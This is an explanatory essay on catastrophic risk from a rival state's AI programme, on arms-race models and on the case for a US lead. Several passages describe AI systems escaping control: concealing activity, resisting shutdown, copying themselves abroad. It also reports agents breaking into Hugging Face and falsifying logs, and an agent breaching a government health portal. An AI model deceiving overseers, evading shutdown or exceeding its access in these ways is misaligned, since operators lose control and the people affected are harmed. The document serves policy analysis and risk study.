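# Catastrophic risk from a rival state's AI programme, and how far domestic safety work can reduce it

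## How another country's AI programme can cause a catastrophe at home

A country can make its own artificial intelligence (AI) safe and still suffer a catastrophe that begins in another country's programme. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, war between great powers or a lasting loss of human control over AI. The concern is mostly about the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI. For Washington, the practical question is how much safety work on American systems can achieve if a Chinese military or state programme could cause the same disaster. Beijing faces the same question about the American programme.

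An AI accident in China could harm Americans even if every laboratory in the United States tested its systems thoroughly, kept them under control and released nothing dangerous. For example, a Chinese laboratory that works for the armed forces might build an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) to probe foreign computer networks, but test it badly. The agent could then go beyond its instructions and shut down hospitals in several American cities, without anyone in Beijing having ordered it. The hospital example comes from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. He gave it to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, as the sort of accident that the two governments might want to warn each other about.

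### The programmes and who runs them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chips. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. If it publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it.

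In the United States, private companies build the frontier models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The armed forces, which are part of the Department of War (the Department of Defense until 2025), are customers of these companies. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) describes the department's plan to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on its classified and unclassified networks.

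China's best models also come from companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping heads. Lim (*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, 2026) recounts that by January 2026 purges had removed five of the six commission members Xi appointed in 2022, leaving only Xi and a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

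Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese state draws commercial firms and universities into military development, so outsiders can't easily tell a company's work from the army's. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that two US House committees cite procurement records in which the PLA sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. But an army can run a published model without directing the company that made it, and the records don't show whether the PLA directs the companies behind these models.

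A country's lead is the length of time by which its best models are ahead of its rival's. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Military AI and frontier AI under state control

A state's "AI programme" can mean either military AI or frontier AI under state control. Military AI is software for particular jobs in war: picking out targets, steering drones, or decision support, in which a program sorts data and proposes options to a commander, who decides. Frontier AI under state control is a general-purpose model that a government owns, funds or can direct, whether or not the military uses it.

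Targeting programs and frontier models pose different dangers. A targeting program that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher kills the people on the bus and, when tensions are high, may start a wider conflict. A sufficiently advanced frontier model might design a pathogen and copy itself to servers abroad, neither of which a targeting program can do. Such a model could be running in a civilian data centre, where an inspector looking for weapons would find none.

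The debate often confuses the dangers of military AI with the danger of AI that escapes human control, partly because the same vocabulary is used for both. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) warns of "loss of control", which there includes a battle that moves too fast for its commanders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and that is how it is used below. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little about this second danger, and a Chinese military order for drone swarms is weak evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Trump administration has added to the confusion by adopting "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general.

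The categories overlap when an army puts a general-purpose model into its command system, as both countries' armed forces appear to be preparing to do. Faults in the frontier model then become faults in the command system.

### Loss of control abroad

Bengio and colleagues explain that an AI system can escape its operators only if three conditions hold. It must be able to conceal what it is doing, carry out long plans and keep running when people try to shut it down. It must tend to use those abilities against its operators' intentions. And somebody must have deployed it where it can do damage, for example with access to a power grid or permission to run code on a cloud platform.

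Nobody would build in the propensity on purpose, but it can arise by accident, because training rewards what a system does regardless of why it does it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, going to the coin and going to the spot had looked the same. Researchers call such a mismatch between a system's goals and its developers' intentions misalignment. A military laboratory in a hurry could produce it in a system with much wider access than a game-playing agent has.

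A superintelligent system could easily cross borders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that such a system could spread copies of itself over the internet, break into critical systems or steal information to bargain with. Once copies run on machines in several countries, the state that built the system can no longer stop it by switching off its own data centre.

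Experts disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is, and some think it implausible at any level of AI capability. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not operate on their own for long enough to cause one, and that the worrying behaviours appeared in rudimentary form in laboratory tests. Events that summer weakened the second part of that judgement. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As VOA describes them, neither incident came near a catastrophe, but the Australian breach is a real case of an American AI agent causing trouble in another country.

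### Deliberate attack

An AI system that does exactly what its operators want is dangerous if they want to do harm. A government could take a capable model without refusals, either by removing those a commercial developer built in or by never adding any, and use it to find weaknesses in another country's electricity or banking software. It could then choose when to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which report that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Several companies also released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards restrict only the companies' own users, so they have no effect on a model that a foreign army trains and runs for itself.

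Solving misalignment would not stop a rival state from misusing an AI system that obeys it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat such misuse as a separate risk that technical alignment research does not remove. They add that catastrophic misuse could become more likely if people learned that a takeover by a misaligned system is unrealistic. This is plausible because a government that trusts its system to obey has one less reason not to use it.

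The attacker need not be the rival state at all. A Chinese company might publish a model's weights for ordinary commercial reasons and a terrorist group elsewhere might download them. Safeguards on such models are relatively easy to remove, and release is irreversible, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats their misuse as a shared international interest. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into a product:

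expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They judge that AI help with planning will probably lead to more attempts and a higher success rate. They are less sure about severity, because someone still has to physically make and deliver the weapon. They estimate the direction of these changes but not their size.

The largest attack anyone discusses is a disarming strike, in which AI locates a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an enemy can destroy them all at once. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from doing this. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of such a strike alone might make states quick to launch their own weapons.

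### A crisis that escalates by mistake

Military AI could help start a war that neither side planned, even if no one has built a rogue system. Suppose that Chinese and American ships are facing each other near Taiwan. Software on one side combines radar, satellite data and intercepted signals, and wrongly reports that the other side is preparing to fire, because the data were poor or someone had tampered with them. The commander has only minutes, too little time for anyone to inspect the algorithm's workings, and moves forces as a precaution. Software on the other side detects the movement and reports that an attack is being prepared. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, attributes the danger to the combination of opaque algorithms, unreliable data and little time to decide. He thinks the danger is greatest at the nuclear level, where a state that doubts its weapons would survive a first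 strike may feel that it must launch them before they are destroyed.

Superpowers have been through many crises without fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues put the Cold War record down to management that was sometimes barely successful. It depended on direct communication, on having hours to decide, on the slack between patrons and the smaller forces they backed, and on nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. AI wears away at several of these. Their model of how a smaller conflict draws in the great powers makes the effect easy to see:

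P(great-power war) = R(conflict) × R(involvement) × R(escalation) × (1 − R(de-escalation))

The terms stand for how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers enter them on opposing sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often diplomacy relieves the pressure. To use invented figures, if faster weapons reduce diplomacy's success rate from 98 crises in 100 to 96 and the other terms stay the same, the probability of war doubles, because failures rise from 2 in 100 to 4.

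Armies usually answer this objection by saying that a human decides. Lim counted 45 articles in the PLA's official newspaper in 2018 that asserted the commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations, and 153 in 2025. He notes that the articles show what the institution has authorised but can't show what officers believe. The commander's final authority is also a limited safeguard if the commander has four minutes to decide and only information from the software to go on.

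### Competition that wears down safety

Making an AI system safe takes extra time or money, or reduces its capability. Researchers call this the safety tax. A developer who fears coming second has a reason to do less safety work. The rival hears of this, or assumes it, and does the same. Competition therefore makes each of the other dangers more likely in both countries at once. Rendall and colleagues say that a race also leaves less time for work on alignment, encourages secrecy and makes joint research harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that people in a race are less likely to notice signs of danger. Economists and others have built formal models of such races, but the results depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

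Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a January 2026 memo in which Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth has also said his department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign so far that China is racing to superintelligence, but they think Beijing may feel compelled to start if the American talk of a race takes hold. In that case, American conduct would have made the rival programme more dangerous.

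### What safety work at home can reach

Domestic safety work means the research, testing, security and regulation that lower the risk from AI developed in one's own country. It acts most directly on competition. A law can stop American laboratories from deploying untested systems, whatever China does. But it does not bind Chinese laboratories or remove the chance that the rivalry ends in war, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats as a matter more for diplomacy than for AI development.

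In a crisis, domestic safety work covers only one of the two militaries. If the Pentagon tests its own decision-support systems properly, it removes one source of false alarms but leaves the PLA's in place. Domestic work helps even less against a loss of control in China or an attack from there, and its effect is mostly indirect. Security is a partial exception. Chinese military researchers have trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published in AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Some of China's capability therefore came from American laboratories, and tighter access controls might have held some of it back.

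### The four questions in dispute

People who accept all of this still reach opposite conclusions about policy. They part on four questions of fact.

1. What is the rival building? If the PLA is mainly acquiring drones and decision support, the danger lies chiefly in a crisis. A state drive towards superintelligence would give much more weight to loss of control.
2. How safely is the rival building it? A careful Chinese programme would weaken the argument that American restraint merely hands the future to someone reckless.
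3. Does safety work cross borders? Methods that American researchers publish might make Chinese systems safer too, an effect known as spillover. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) sets out the worry on the other side, that sharing such work could also improve a rival's strategic capabilities.
4. Could anyone verify limits on AI, that is, check that the other side keeps an agreement without having to trust it? AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and they expect better algorithms eventually to put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware.

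## How much domestic safety work can reduce the total risk

How much domestic safety work reduces the total risk depends on how the two countries' risks combine. If both programmes continue and either can cause a catastrophe, domestic work always lowers the total risk, but never below the risk from the rival's programme. If the first country to build very powerful AI determines the outcome for everyone, domestic work can raise the total risk by letting a more dangerous rival build it first. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so any figures for either case are illustrative.

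### When either programme can cause the catastrophe

Call the chance that the domestic programme causes a catastrophe d, and the chance that the rival's does r. The world escapes only if both programmes avoid one. When the two risks are independent, the probability of escape is (1 − d)(1 − r), which gives:

total risk = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − r)

| Illustrative case | d | r | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
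| No extra safety work | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Domestic risk halved | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Domestic risk removed | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Domestic risk halved, rival adopts half of the improvement | 5% | 7.5% | about 12.1% |

Halving the domestic risk (d) lowers the total by 4.5 percentage points, and eliminating it still leaves the rival's risk (r) of 10%. Domestic safety work is therefore insufficient by itself, but it is still useful because each percentage point cut from d lowers the total by (1 − r) points. Even if the rival's risk were 50%, halving d from 10% to 5% would lower the total from 55% to 52.5%.

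In the last row, spillover lowers the rival's risk by a quarter. This reduces the total risk by another 2.4 points, more than half the reduction from the work's domestic effect.

### When both programmes fail for the same reason

The formula no longer holds if one cause could make both programmes fail. Misalignment is the obvious candidate, because if Chinese and American laboratories train their systems in similar ways, the same undiscovered flaw could cause failures in both.

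Suppose both programmes rely on the same control method, which has a 5% chance of failing in both at once and otherwise works in both. Suppose also that each side has a separate 5% chance of a blunder. The total risk is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If the home country finds a method that never fails but keeps it secret, the total stays at 14.3%, because the rival's system still fails whenever the old method would have. If both countries adopt the new method, the total drops to 9.8%. Testing that prevents only the domestic blunders also lowers it to 9.8%, without the rival's help.

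Correlated failure therefore affects some kinds of safety work much more than others. Solving a technical problem that both programmes share does little to reduce the total risk until the rival also uses the solution, while ordinary precautions in the domestic programme keep their value.

The total risk changes much less if the two countries share only a hard problem, rather than the particular flaw that causes the disaster. For example, there might be an even chance that alignment is easy, with no risk on either side, or hard, with a 20% risk on each side and the accidents themselves independent. Each country's risk is still 10% on average. The total is 18%, compared with 19% if the risks were fully independent, and halving the domestic risk brings it to 14%.

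### When the first to arrive decides the outcome

Talk of a race usually rests on a different assumption, that the first programme to reach some level of AI decides what happens next. Its system might be able to stop the other programme, or its accident might leave nothing to race for. Only the winner's safety then counts. With q as the chance that the domestic programme arrives first:

risk = q·d + (1 − q)·r

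The safety tax lowers q, because the rival can catch up during the time spent on safety. Suppose safety work cuts d from 0.2 to 0.1 but also cuts q from 0.8 to 0.6.

| Rival's risk (illustrative) | Without the safety work | With the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22 |
| r = 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30 |

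The same work lowers the risk against the safer rival and raises it against the more dangerous one. To find the break-even point, set the two totals equal:

0.16 + 0.2r = 0.06 + 0.4r
0.10 = 0.2r
r = 0.5

In general, if safety work changes d₀ and q₀ to d₁ and q₁, the break-even value of r is (q₀d₀ − q₁d₁) / (q₀ − q₁). With these figures, the work reduces the total risk as long as the rival's programme is less than five times as dangerous as the improved domestic one. Two people who agree completely about American safety research can still disagree about whether to slow down for it if one puts r at 0.4 and the other at 0.6.

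The answer is very sensitive to the size of the safety tax. If the work had cut q only to 0.72, it would have lowered the risk even against a rival that was certain to cause a catastrophe. Work that takes no extra time leaves q unchanged and lowers the risk against any rival. A little spillover can also offset the harm from work that causes delay. In the r = 0.6 case, the work no longer raises the total risk if spillover brings the rival's risk below 0.55.

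The formula counts a safe victory by the rival as no loss, which people who fear domination by the rival would dispute. Someone who thinks such a victory is a fifth as bad as a catastrophe should replace r with r + 0.2(1 − r). This raises the value from 0.4 to 0.52, just above break-even, and reverses the conclusion. Some disagreements about the safety tax are therefore about how bad a rival victory would be.

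How much a delay reduces q depends on the size of the lead and on how the follower makes progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a country that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has discovered. The second source dries up as the gap closes. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader stops, a the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that borrowed knowledge closes each month. The follower then draws level after:

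T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. The leader could therefore pause for longer than its six-month lead suggests.

Whether unilateral restraint helps or does harm also depends on when it comes. Using figures largely from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan puts the global risk at 80% if both countries race and 29% if only the leader pauses for a year. In the same scenario, a monthly ceiling on domestic risk makes the leader's own programme safer but raises the global risk, because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. These percentages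 follow from the scenario and are not estimates of real risk.

### Models in which each side reacts to the other

In both formulas the rival's risk is fixed, although it may depend on how hard the other side is racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is high, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

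Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team does not mind who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. If one of n teams trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now faces an extra ε of disaster risk. The gain and the loss balance at:

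s = µ / (e·n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With µ = 1 and two teams at maximum enmity, each chooses s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises the risk to 67%, while halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. These inputs are illustrative, but more teams and more enmity generally increase the risk in this version of the model.

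Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when that capability is low, but a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader reduces safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity level e, up to a maximum of 1, so it is fully cautious if its lead is at least e.

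Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge, when enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of beating a rival is:

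P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is near zero, the outcome is almost a coin toss and cutting corners gains little. If m is very large, the side with the slightest advantage wins, as in the older model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, which in the plotted example means m above about 6.

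The effect of laboratories disclosing their progress to a foreign rival depends on the stage of the race. Early on, when success is mostly luck, openness can persuade a weak competitor not to gamble, but near the end it can reveal that the race is close and lead both sides to drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s, when American officials wrongly believed they were far behind and built quickly, and the danger of openness with the space race after Sputnik. They give only one historical case for each combination of information and gap, too few to test the model.

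A lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without danger. A capable state that is behind and hates to lose may gamble on its most powerful version because it has no other way to win. If it catches up, it can compete with a safer version, and the danger falls. But if the state that is behind minds losing only moderately, or has little hope of winning, it waits, and the danger rises as the gap narrows.

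### How safer technology can lead to more risk

A successful safety programme might achieve less than its engineers expect, mainly because people may take more risks when they are better protected. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

Stafford and colleagues show that it can even reverse the benefit. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, each attempt to use the most powerful version carries some chance of disaster. If that chance is below about 17%, both states use the most powerful version at every stage. Between 17% and about 20%, the laggard can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can wait as well, and if the two draw level they use only the weaker version. An improvement that lowers the chance from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes the whole race more dangerous, because the laggard stops holding back.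 Further improvements lower the risk again, because both states are already using the most powerful version at every stage.

Safety work can increase the total risk only if a state is still holding back from using a more dangerous version of the technology. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which the major powers were reluctant to deploy in 2022 for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial safety advance might have persuaded them to go ahead. The proof, which covers two evenly matched states, also requires that the weaker version work moderately well and carry little danger. Where enmity is high and both sides already use the most dangerous version, safety work is more likely to reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to make a substantial difference.

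More productive safety research can have the same effect, even if no one deploys a different kind of system. A developer that gets more protection from each month of safety work can use part of the gain to move faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how large that part might be for three competing laboratories in one country. From a starting risk of 75%, an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would lower the risk to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. But they respond by raising the share of compute used to make models more capable from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the range of improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

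In Gan's model, about two-thirds of the benefit remains, while in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's it can disappear. One reason for the difference is that states in the second model choose among a few distinct versions of a technology, so a small improvement can lead a state to use a much more dangerous one. Laboratories in Gan's model instead adjust their speed by degrees. The reversal is therefore more plausible for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to let a weapon fire without human approval, than for the general pace of research.

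### One winner, one round and one decision-maker

The assumption of a single winner greatly affects the estimated risk. For a two-year pause by both countries, Gan calculates a global risk of 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, and 79% if the other country carries on to the end regardless. Any estimate of what restraint can achieve therefore depends heavily on whether the winner could and would stop the loser, which is a political and military question that cannot be settled by modelling AI development.

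Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption in another way, by letting the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. This fits a race in which both sides test dangerous systems along the way. The risk rises as the loser's share of responsibility grows towards a half. Each state bears the whole loss of speed from its own precautions but gets less of the protection, so both take fewer precautions.

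In both *Racing to the Precipice* and the work that added luck to it, each side chooses its safety level only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster may wipe out both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing cannot last, because each firm gains by slowing down. In between, either racing or mutual restraint can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking companies but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

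Their work changes two of the lessons above. In the one-round model of Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance of a rival's progress is often safer. When play continues, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Risk compensation also depends on what the safety work does. Work that makes a system less dangerous at a given distance beyond safe limits favours racing, while work that moves the limits outward faster favours restraint, because a firm that stays within them can then advance more quickly.

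When the game lasts more than one round, the two states can also make bargains that a one-round model cannot include. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries for as long as the laggard forgoes one dangerous technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the US–China race as two identical players, lists the absence of private companies and smaller states among its limitations. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model is somewhat more realistic because it lets governments differ in how much they mind a disaster. If autocracies mind less, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. However, the premise comes from evidence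 about casualties in war, which is weak evidence of how Chinese laboratories treat AI.

People in a race also do not always calculate the way they do in the models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between a safe move worth one step and an unsafe move worth one and a half. Their taste for risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also depended on the opponent's moves, their own early choices and the fear of falling behind. But an unsafe move endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment does not show how people behave when a mistake would kill the other side too.

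Domestic regulation can do more when a country has several competing laboratories instead of a single decision-maker, because it can end the race between them. In Gan's model of three laboratories, a common rule that maximises their joint profits lowers the risk from 75% to 6%. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less. However, the rule lengthens the dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69, and the model contains no foreign rival. In Gan's two-country scenario, a leader that halts can stay ahead for 12 months. If the common rule may delay the finish by no more than that, the risk falls only to 47%.

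## The case for staying ahead of the rival state

Someone can argue for keeping an American lead without believing that American AI is safe. The argument rests on the claim that slowing down at home would leave most of the danger in place, because China would carry on. In its strongest form it has five steps:

1. China will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does.
2. China has no free press, independent courts or opposition party, so its government can hide mistakes more easily and nobody can stop it from misusing AI. Its programme is therefore more dangerous than the American one.
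3. If the United States slows down alone, China is more likely to get there first.
4. A lead gives the United States time for safety work, better defences and something to bargain with.
5. The United States should therefore protect its lead and refuse safety measures that would use it up for little in return.

In terms of the break-even formula, this argument assumes that the rival's risk is high and that restraint greatly reduces the chance of arriving first. But a country could arrive first and still suffer a catastrophe, so the argument is about safety only if a lead protects against one.

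President Trump gave a shorter version of this argument in a November interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026): "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." He said he did not mind guardrails for AI safety, but "I don't want to put us in a deep second position", and added that China has none. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that China has the guardrail of a totalitarian state, where whatever Xi says goes. That answers only part of the worry, because a leader with such power can shut down a reckless laboratory overnight, but nobody can stop him from using its system himself.

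### Time for safety work

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead over China would give American laboratories time for safety work. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and make a decade of progress in a year or less. Researchers would then have to learn quickly how to control systems much more capable than themselves. If a Chinese programme were two months behind, they would risk losing the lead by stopping when something looked wrong. With a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it for extra safety work and still finish first. Aschenbrenner also wanted the laboratories to guard their models and research secrets much more closely, because theft by a rival would erase the lead.

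The obvious objection is that leaders rarely give up any of a lead for safety. Events in September 2026 tested this fairly directly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump replied the next day that he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", and that winning would help address the risks. A day later he posted that the United States was leading "by a lot", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’*. So he thought the lead was large and still declined to give up any of it. He told Douthat that the risk is "not nearly as real" as people say, and a president who believes that has little reason to give up a lead to reduce it. Others in his party are less dismissive. Republic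 World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, as wanting "some guardrails" while calling the loss of the American edge a national security threat.

Supporters of a lead can reply that it is too early to use it for safety work, because the extra time will be most valuable when systems are close to being uncontrollable. Aschenbrenner had this later use in mind. But slowing the leader late in development raised the global risk in Gan's two-country scenario. Waiting also requires knowing how long the lead is. Trump told Douthat that China was a year behind. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, had earlier put the gap at "three to six months", according to PC Gamer. A nine-month safety programme would fit within Trump's estimate but not Sacks's.

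Anthropic uses the argument for staying ahead in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

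The national argument also faces a difficulty because several of Anthropic's closest competitors are American. If Anthropic is a year ahead of China but OpenAI is only a few weeks behind, Anthropic cannot use that year to slow down without being overtaken. The US government would have to make all the American laboratories slow down together, as the common rule does in Gan's model of three laboratories, but Trump has rejected tighter oversight.

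Companies also have a commercial interest in the argument. When OpenAI asked the government for help against Chinese competition in 2025, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told GZERO Media (2025) that "they use the national security narrative to advance their commercial goals". This motive is a reason to check their claims about how close China is, though it does not make the argument false.

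### Defence against the rival's models

Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that cyberattackers were using. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his remarks but does not explain how the lead would protect anyone.

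Anthropic's Claude Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software, so it could help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Anthropic and the US administration at first restricted access to it. If the people who maintain important software get such a model before attackers do, they can repair the flaws first, and the lead over the rival state determines how long they have. That may not be long. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would have them shortly. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defence, warned that Beijing may be closer to its own Mythos "than many U.S. policymakers hope".

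Repairing software protects against more than deliberate attack. A hospital that has repaired its software is harder to break into, whether the intruder is a Chinese officer or an AI agent that has escaped from a Chinese laboratory. But a lead in AI provides this protection only if someone uses it to make the repairs, and software repairs do not help against a pathogen or a false alarm in a naval crisis.

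### Bargaining from strength

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would build quickly, secure its supply chain and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use its advantage to achieve military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same terms. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States make China a similar offer once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would agree not to interfere with China and to share the peaceful benefits, in return for China accepting safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology.

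Both plans need the losing side to give in peacefully. A government that expects to lose permanently might instead rush its most dangerous system into use, as a laggard can in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. Aschenbrenner recognised that it might also make a last military attempt at sabotage, and hoped the offer would prevent this.

Amodei's plan also depends on other countries wanting to join. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security thought the initiatives in Trump's AI plan would need sustained diplomacy to rebuild America's reputation as a reliable technology partner (CNAS, 2025). In November 2026 Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, "because China will take all of them" (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*, 2026). If he carries out the threat, the coalition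 will have less to offer the countries it wants to win over.

A state can seek a lead in AI while holding talks with its rival. Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told reporters that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI. According to Mint, he still wanted them to share good practice in testing advanced models and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents.

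### Export controls on chips

Export controls are meant to preserve the lead by limiting the rival's compute. A Chinese laboratory with fewer advanced chips has to train smaller models or take longer to train large ones. It can also run fewer copies of a finished model, which limits how many agents it could use in an attack and how many could escape from it. Both effects could make the Chinese programme less dangerous for a time, even if nobody in it became more careful. The controls do much less to limit military AI such as targeting software, which can run on far fewer chips than a frontier model needs.

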